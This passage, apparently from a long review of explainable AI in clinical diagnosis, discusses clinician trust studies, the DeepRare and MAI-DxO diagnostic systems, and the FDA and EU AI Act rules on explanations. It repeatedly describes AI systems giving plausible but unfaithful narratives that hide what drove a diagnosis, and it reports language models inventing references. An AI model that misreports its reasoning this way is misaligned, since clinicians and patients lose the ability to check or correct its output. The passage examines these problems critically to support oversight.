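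The comparison also did not establish which list faithfully described what the model had relied on. The researchers judged the lists partly by whether they named the vital sign that set off the alarm. But the model made its prediction up to eight hours earlier, and it could have relied on something else, such as how long the patient had been in hospital. One senior nurse said that length of stay added little, since everyone knows that long stays are risky, and the researchers recommend emphasising trends in vital signs instead. If the model did rely on length of stay, following that recommendation would make the explanation less faithful, though more useful to clinicians.

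### What doctors and patients find satisfying

An explanation of Addison's disease could be causal, mechanistic or counterfactual. A causal explanation might be that failing adrenal glands have lowered the patient's sodium. A mechanistic one would add that sodium falls because the adrenals make too little of the hormone aldosterone, which makes the kidneys lose salt. A counterfactual one describes what would have changed the answer. For example, the system would not have suggested Addison's disease if the morning cortisol had been normal.

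*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news summary on Bioengineer.org, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning.

Perhaps patients want to know what would have to be different for the diagnosis to change, while doctors want an account that resembles their own reasoning. We can't tell from satisfaction scores whether this is true, or whether either group would have spotted a wrong diagnosis. Counterfactual explanations have the advantage of being directly testable, here by changing the cortisol result and rerunning the system.

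The way an explanation is presented also affects how people rate it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested explanations of QCancer, a tool that estimates a person's risk of cancer, on members of the public and medical students. Some explanations used SHAP and others used a simpler method called Occlusion-1. Participants reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1, but when the researchers separated format from content, only the text version of Occlusion-1 did better than the SHAP chart. Participants seem to have been responding more to the text format than to the method.

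### How researchers measure trust

Most research on clinicians' trust relies on asking them about it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) reviewed the literature up to March 2023 and found only ten studies that had measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, two found that the effect depended on the explanation, and three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion.

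The studies behind those results measured trust in very different ways. In one, 70 per cent of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but this figure does not come from comparing their trust before and after. Another used radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for trust, although a radiologist may be confident because she has rejected the AI's advice. The study closest to narrative explanations turned SHAP values into ordinary language for intensive care clinicians and reported more trust, but did not clearly state how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust.

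Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, with or without explanations. Only 57 measured trust explicitly. Of those, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the AI, and 6 used a calibration metric, which compares reliance with whether the AI was right; some used several methods. Twenty-eight found increased trust or willingness to use the system, 11 found trust that matched the AI's competence, and 10 found too much trust or too little.

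The figure of 11 may be too high. Only six studies used a calibration metric, so at least five of the 11 must have used other evidence of the match, such as better accuracy, which can also come from accepting more good advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) identifies 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, mostly heat maps. The results depended heavily on what each study measured.

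| Outcome measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations look best on outcomes that researchers usually measure by asking clinicians for their opinion, and worst on safety. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, which is too few for a firm conclusion and a small number for a field that often presents explanations as a protection against error. Most of the 51 studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

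Even the row for diagnostic decisions somewhat overstates the benefit of explanations. In one study the review cites as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when a heat map was added. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the gain, and the further 0.8 points from the heat map were not statistically significant.

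### Why more trust may not be better

Average trust ratings alone can't show whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong. Suppose clinicians rate their trust in each piece of AI advice from 1 to 5, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and every rating is 4 without explanations. Explanations that are equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong raise every rating to 4.5. Explanations that reveal errors raise the ratings of right advice to 4.5 but lower those of wrong advice to 2, so the average is still 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the first kind of explanation increased trust and the second had no effect.

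If the AI were wrong more often, the revealing explanation would lower average trust, and a hospital that wanted its staff to trust the system might discard the explanation. To avoid this, researchers would have to record trust separately for right and wrong advice, which they cannot do with a single questionnaire at the end of a study.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that trust in AI is not good in itself, because accuracy suffers when clinicians trust wrong advice too much or distrust correct advice. They add that none of the ten studies they reviewed examined how much trust would be appropriate. Strong and colleagues warn against treating reported trust as evidence that clinicians rely on AI appropriately, and recommend measuring ratings, behaviour and correctness together.

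### When opinions and results differ

Several studies in the imaging review show why clinicians' ratings are not enough to judge explanations by. In one, 27 ophthalmologists often claimed to understand more than they showed when tested. In a study of ten clinicians, SHAP was the preferred explanation in 58 per cent of cases, but Ud Din and colleagues report 86 per cent compliance with the AI even on cases the researchers had deliberately misclassified. When 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases, adding more explanation lowered their accuracy but left their trust ratings unchanged.

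Accuracy can also improve with little or no change in trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays with or without marks indicating the evidence for the AI's advice. The marks made non-radiologists more accurate (P = 0.042), but had little or no effect on trust or on their confidence in their diagnoses. A hospital that relied on a trust survey would have seen no reason to include the marks.

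The two imaging studies with good results on safety used explanations designed to make clinicians think. In one, ten clinicians saw arguments both for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust matched the AI's performance more closely. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. Both studies were small, but their results fit Fok and Weld's conjecture that people choosing between possibilities need to see the case for more than one.

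Ud Din and colleagues are also enthusiastic about counterfactual explanations, largely because 118 participants in an experiment trusted them more, and found them more satisfying, than two kinds of heat map. But the participants were not medical experts, as the reviewers note, so their ratings are weak evidence about clinicians. Like the patient proxies' ratings, they may mainly show that lay people like this kind of explanation.

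### Time, colleagues and responsibility

Interviews are much better at showing why explanations fail in practice. In a study that Rosenbacke and colleagues review, Naiseh and colleagues interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists about advice on cancer prescriptions. Some skipped the explanations because they found them redundant or complicated, or because reading them delayed the decision. Others misunderstood them or read them only to confirm what they already thought. An experiment might record the same wrong answer from all of them, but the remedies differ. Shortening the text, for example, could help clinicians who skip it but wouldn't help those who read it only for confirmation.

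Experiments also usually test clinicians one at a time, whereas in a hospital they have to persuade one another. A junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than somebody's intuition. A written explanation would probably be even easier to use this way, since a doctor can read it aloud or copy it into the notes. An unfaithful explanation may then mislead colleagues who never saw the AI's output.

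Strong and colleagues found that AI often creates work that speed measurements leave out, including verifying its output, settling disagreements and explaining its behaviour to colleagues or patients.

For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians about the errors they anticipated from medical AI, and they stress that physicians both are and feel legally responsible for what happens to their patients. Because a doctor may have to justify her decision later, she has a motive for wanting an explanation, and that motive has little to do with accuracy. A fluent explanation would meet that need even if it did not report how the system reached its answer.

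In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on the output. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, but they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. A clinician who suspects a diagnosis is wrong needs to know whom to tell and whether the hospital will back her if she overrides it, and she cannot learn either from the system's explanation.

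## Explanations tied to records and sources, and what regulators require

A hospital can choose a system that keeps records so that its doctors don't have to depend on prose alone. The system's account of a diagnosis may mix logged actions, linked claims and free text. Logged actions are steps the system records as it works, such as opening a document or ordering a test. Linked claims are statements with a reference to a chart entry or a publication. Free text is everything else, usually including the assessment of the evidence and the conclusion.

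The explanation of the suspected lung clot might look like this if the system separated the layers:

| Layer | Content | What the doctor can check | Does the referral note appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged actions | Opened the referral note, the vital signs and the nursing notes; searched for guidelines on pulmonary embolism | That each action took place, and when | Yes, among the documents opened |
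| Linked claims | Pulse 118 (vital signs); flight four days ago (nursing notes); both raise suspicion of a clot (guideline) | That the source exists and supports the claim | No |
| Free text | "Together, these findings make pulmonary embolism the most likely diagnosis." | Whether the argument is good medicine | No |

A doctor who opened every link would find that every claim was true, but would learn nothing about the "?PE". The links do help her catch made-up claims. If the language model had invented the pulse, for example, she would see that at once from the vital signs chart.

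The referral note appears only in the log. The entry shows that the system retrieved the note, but not that the note determined the diagnosis, since the system also opened the vital signs. The order of events may hint at what influenced the system. If it searched for guidelines on pulmonary embolism after opening the note but before opening the vital signs, the pulse cannot have prompted the search. But if somebody pastes the whole record into a language model at once, the log has only one entry, so there is no order to examine.

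Logs are more useful for ruling causes out than for confirming them. For example, if no X-ray reached the system, its description of a hazy lung cannot be based on one, however convincing it sounds.

Rerunning the model without the note could show whether the note determined the diagnosis. A log makes this test possible if it stores the exact input and the model version.

### References in a system for rare diseases

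*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which collects evidence in a memory bank that starts empty for each case. One program converts the doctor's description into standard terms for symptoms and signs. Others search the web for medical literature and a database for similar patients, and existing diagnostic tools suggest diseases. The software adds all this to the memory bank, and a language model drafts a list of diagnoses. If the patient has had genetic sequencing, another program ranks the gene variants and the model revises the list. The system then searches for literature on each proposed disease and reconsiders whether it fits. If no disease passes this check, the cycle starts again. The doctor receives a ranked list, with reasoning and references for each disease.

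DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57 per cent of cases on average when given only symptoms and signs. On 163 cases from a Shanghai hospital, it did so in 64.4 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent for five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. The physicians could use search engines but not AI.

Ten specialists then checked the references in 180 cases, with three of them reviewing each case. They counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the system's final diagnosis, and average accuracy was 95.4 per cent. Some failures were web addresses that the language model had invented. Others were sources unrelated to the patient's true disease, because the diagnosis was wrong.

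The paper's abstract describes the result as 95.4 per cent agreement with DeepRare's reasoning chains. This overstates the result, because the specialists judged only the references. A doctor or a language model can cite an excellent article on Addison's disease in support of a wrong diagnosis of it.

The references must have looked good in most of the cases DeepRare got wrong. Its first choice is wrong about 43 per cent of the time. If the 180 cases had the same error rate, the references for wrong diagnoses must have averaged at least 89 per cent for the overall figure to reach 95.4, even if every reference for a right diagnosis was perfect. A reference that passes the specialists' check is therefore at most about 1.1 times as common with a right diagnosis as with a wrong one, which makes it very weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

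Zhao and colleagues also had three specialists classify 200 cases in which the correct disease was not among DeepRare's first five.

| Main fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 82 |
| Chose a disease that closely resembles the right one | 77 |
| Chose a related disease | 31 |
| Got a fact wrong in the reasoning | 5 |
| Linked evidence wrongly | 5 |

Checking facts and links is therefore likely to expose few of these misses, since errors in them were the main fault in only 10 of the 200, though some of the others may also have had a bad link. The most common fault is in how the findings are weighed, which is usually written as free text. In one example, DeepRare gave too much weight to antinuclear antibodies, which occur in many conditions, and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which was far more specific. A doctor could have opened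 sources for both findings and found nothing wrong with either, because spotting the error required knowing which finding mattered more.

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes HEG-TKG, a system whose method of linking evidence is better suited to this problem. The system compares two diseases that somebody has named in advance and traces the evidence for each feature that might separate them. This resembles Fok and Weld's suggestion of drawing the path to every exit of the maze. It could help with the 77 cases in which DeepRare chose a lookalike, but only if someone had already thought of the right disease. DeepRare's strength is proposing candidates from among thousands, and the paper argues that a single accuracy table could not fairly compare the two systems.

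### A record of how the diagnosis developed

Microsoft's MAI-DxO keeps a transcript of an investigation from the first question to the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, a doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask questions or order tests to learn more. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up one that fits the case.

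In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to needless expense and one checks the others' work. The five agree on each step before the system takes it. Their opinions are not independent, since the same model writes all of them.

The paper prints the transcript for a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and large blood vessels. After three rounds of questions, the panel ranked IgG4-related disease first, Erdheim-Chester disease second and lymphoma third. It noted that a markedly high level of the antibody IgG4 would strongly support its first choice, and ordered the test. The result was normal, so the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to first and IgG4-related disease to third. It then named the cells that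 would confirm Erdheim-Chester disease and ordered a biopsy, which found them.

This is better evidence than an account written at the end. A language model that already has the diagnosis can arrange the findings to suit it, but it can't change a prediction the software stored before the result came back. The transcript still isn't proof. The IgG4 result arrived with other blood tests, including raised markers of inflammation, and any of them could have changed the ranking. The notes are also free text, and logging them proves only that the model wrote them at that moment. And the gatekeeper, which had access to the true diagnosis, made up both the IgG4 result and the biopsy findings.

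A transcript also lets a doctor see what the system never asked. In another case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's model o3, working without the panel, settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and got the diagnosis wrong after tests and visits costing $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before it ordered any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. A doctor might have found o3's final explanation quite persuasive, but if she had thought of hand sanitiser, she could have seen from the list of questions that o3 hadn't asked about it.

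With o3 as its language model, one version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9 per cent of the cases correctly. The 21 general physicians who tried the 56 most recent cases got 19.9 per cent right, though they could not consult search engines or colleagues as they would at work. Physicians also reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Other physicians graded 112 final diagnoses and largely agreed with the language model's marking. These checks make the accuracy figures more credible, but they did not examine the panel's reasoning.

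### Opening the sources

A link can expose an error only if somebody opens it. DeepRare's reviewers had to judge every reference, so their scores do not show how often a doctor on a ward would look at one. Some clinicians in Naiseh's interviews skipped the explanations to save time, and following a link takes longer than reading an explanation.

Opening a few links is also a weak check. Suppose an account has ten references, and each independently has a 95.4 per cent chance of being accurate. About 38 per cent of such accounts will contain at least one inaccurate reference. If there is exactly one, a doctor who opens two of the ten at random will miss it four times out of five. She may also trust the account more just because it has links, including links to sources she has not read.

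Hospitals could measure how clinicians use sources fairly easily, since software can log clicks as well as searches. It would be useful to know how often clinicians open a source before they accept a diagnosis, whether they do so more often when the diagnosis is wrong, and whether they then change their minds.

### Accuracy on similar cases

A system can also show how often it has been right about patients like this one, which requires no claim about its reasoning. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of figure on 272 American adults from the recruitment site Prolific. They guessed whether people in a census survey earned more or less than $80,000 a year, so the task was not medical, and none of them took part as clinicians.

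The researchers built an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. They then trained a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no questions, to sort people into groups by whether the AI tended to be right about them. Participants in one condition saw the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, for example 82.5 per cent, alongside its overall accuracy. Others saw the AI's answer alone, its answer with the overall accuracy, or its answer with its confidence. A control group worked without AI. After ten practice cases, all participants judged 40 people and learned after each one whether their judgement was right.

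The table shows the average scores and the odds of following the AI relative to those of participants who saw only its answer, where 1 means no difference.

| Information shown | Score | Odds, AI right | Odds, AI wrong with a high figure | Odds, AI wrong with a low figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
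| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

"High" and "low" refer to the confidence or the similar-case accuracy, which the researchers matched. They chose the eight wrong answers so that four had a misleadingly high figure and four had a suitably low one.

Seeing the AI's overall accuracy seems to have made people somewhat more likely to follow it whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong answers could be due to chance. The similar-case figure helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, as long as the figure itself was sound. A low figure nearly halved the odds that they would follow a wrong answer, while a high one nearly doubled those odds.

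The group shown accuracy on similar cases scored 3.5 points higher than the controls, which was just significant, and the group shown overall accuracy scored 1.6 points higher, which was not. The usual summary, that the first improved decisions and the second did not, is therefore true only in comparison with the controls. The two groups differed by only 1.9 points, and with about 55 people in each, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 1.5 points worse to 5.3 points better for the similar-case group. Plain confidence did at least as well as either. The researchers also recruited the controls separately instead of assigning people to that group at random.

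*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by much the same team, recommends similar-case figures to doctors, apparently based on the same experiment. Its abstract calls the figure especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The earlier results do not support this. In those cases, people who saw the similar-case figure were significantly more likely to follow the wrong answer than people who saw the answer alone. They were somewhat less likely to follow it than people who saw the confidence figure, but that difference was not significant.

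The idea still suits medicine in some ways. Suppose a hospital finds that 90 per cent of its system's diagnoses of pulmonary embolism are correct overall, but only 55 per cent are correct when the referral already mentioned the condition. A doctor who sees the second figure would know to order a scan, even if the narrative discusses only the pulse and the flight. But someone has to include the referral's wording among the features that define similar patients, and the hospital needs enough past cases with confirmed diagnoses. If the system was right in seven out of ten cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 35 and 93 per cent, and many of the diseases in DeepRare's tests had ten cases or fewer.

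### The American exemption

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision support software from regulation by excluding it from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that a doctor can check the software's recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026 to replace one from 6 January.

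The FDA calls software "non-device" if it meets four conditions and regulates the rest as devices, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). First, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, which excludes any system that reads chest X-rays. Second, it must work with medical information, and third, it must support or advise a health professional. Fourth, in wording quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, the maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

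According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The software should also present relevant facts about the individual patient, including what remains unknown, according to an article in the National Law Review.

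Another article in the National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how quickly the professional has to decide, and how automated the software is, when it judges whether she can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not defined a time-critical decision. A doctor who suspects a clot in the lung may have to act within the hour, so the FDA could well regard software that helps with that diagnosis as a device. It might exempt the same software when it helps to investigate months of tiredness and weight loss.

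Whether a plausible but unfaithful narrative could satisfy the fourth condition depends on what "the basis" means. The account of the clot passes if the basis is the medical grounds for a recommendation, because the doctor can check the pulse, the flight and the guideline herself, but it fails if the basis is whatever led the software to its output, because it omits the referral note. The recommended disclosures fit the first reading better. A doctor would learn from them that the system takes referral notes as an input, which is useful, but not that a note had determined this diagnosis. These descriptions of the guidance don't mention developers having to test whether a narrative is faithful, and Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

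So an unfaithful narrative would probably be enough for the exemption, and a fluent one might even help a developer argue that professionals can review the basis for the software's recommendations. The statute also refers to what the maker intends, not to what doctors do. Exempt software does not go through the FDA's device checks, which leaves the doctor's own review as a main safeguard. Yet even the trained physicians in Qazi's first trial did much worse when the advice contained errors.

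The 2026 guidance may also make one-sided explanations more common. Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will not enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. This policy is sensible where only one option is reasonable, but less so where other diagnoses are also plausible.

### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no similar exemption for software whose advice a doctor can check. Under the Act as passed, most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to explanations.

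Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and even a good narrative explanation cannot replace that log. But the log does not have to identify what caused an output, so a system could comply by listing the referral note among everything else it opened.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. The last item resembles the similar-case figure that Behzad and colleagues tested, although it appears in the instructions instead of beside each diagnosis. The article does not require a narrative for every output. If a maker provides one that hides the influence of the referral note, a regulator could reasonably object that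 it leads doctors to mistake the diagnosis for a second opinion. But the article does not mention faithfulness, so the objection would depend on how the regulator reads "appropriately".

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A persuasive narrative makes oversight harder if it increases acceptance of wrong diagnoses, as text did in Kayser's X-ray experiment. Yet a maker might claim to comply by adding a warning and an override button. An experiment with planted errors would be much better evidence that oversight works, but the article does not require one.

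These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation after a decision that seriously affects them. It covers the uses that the Act lists separately as high-risk, which include emergency triage of patients but not diagnosis in general. Whoever used the AI system, usually the hospital, must explain the part it played and the main elements of the decision. This explanation concerns the decision as a whole more than the model's computation. Suppose the system had put the patient with the suspected clot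 at the front of an emergency queue. The hospital could tell him truthfully that an AI system had rated his case as urgent, and that a nurse had agreed because of his pulse and his recent flight. He would still not know that the system had flagged a possible clot because of his own doctor's note.
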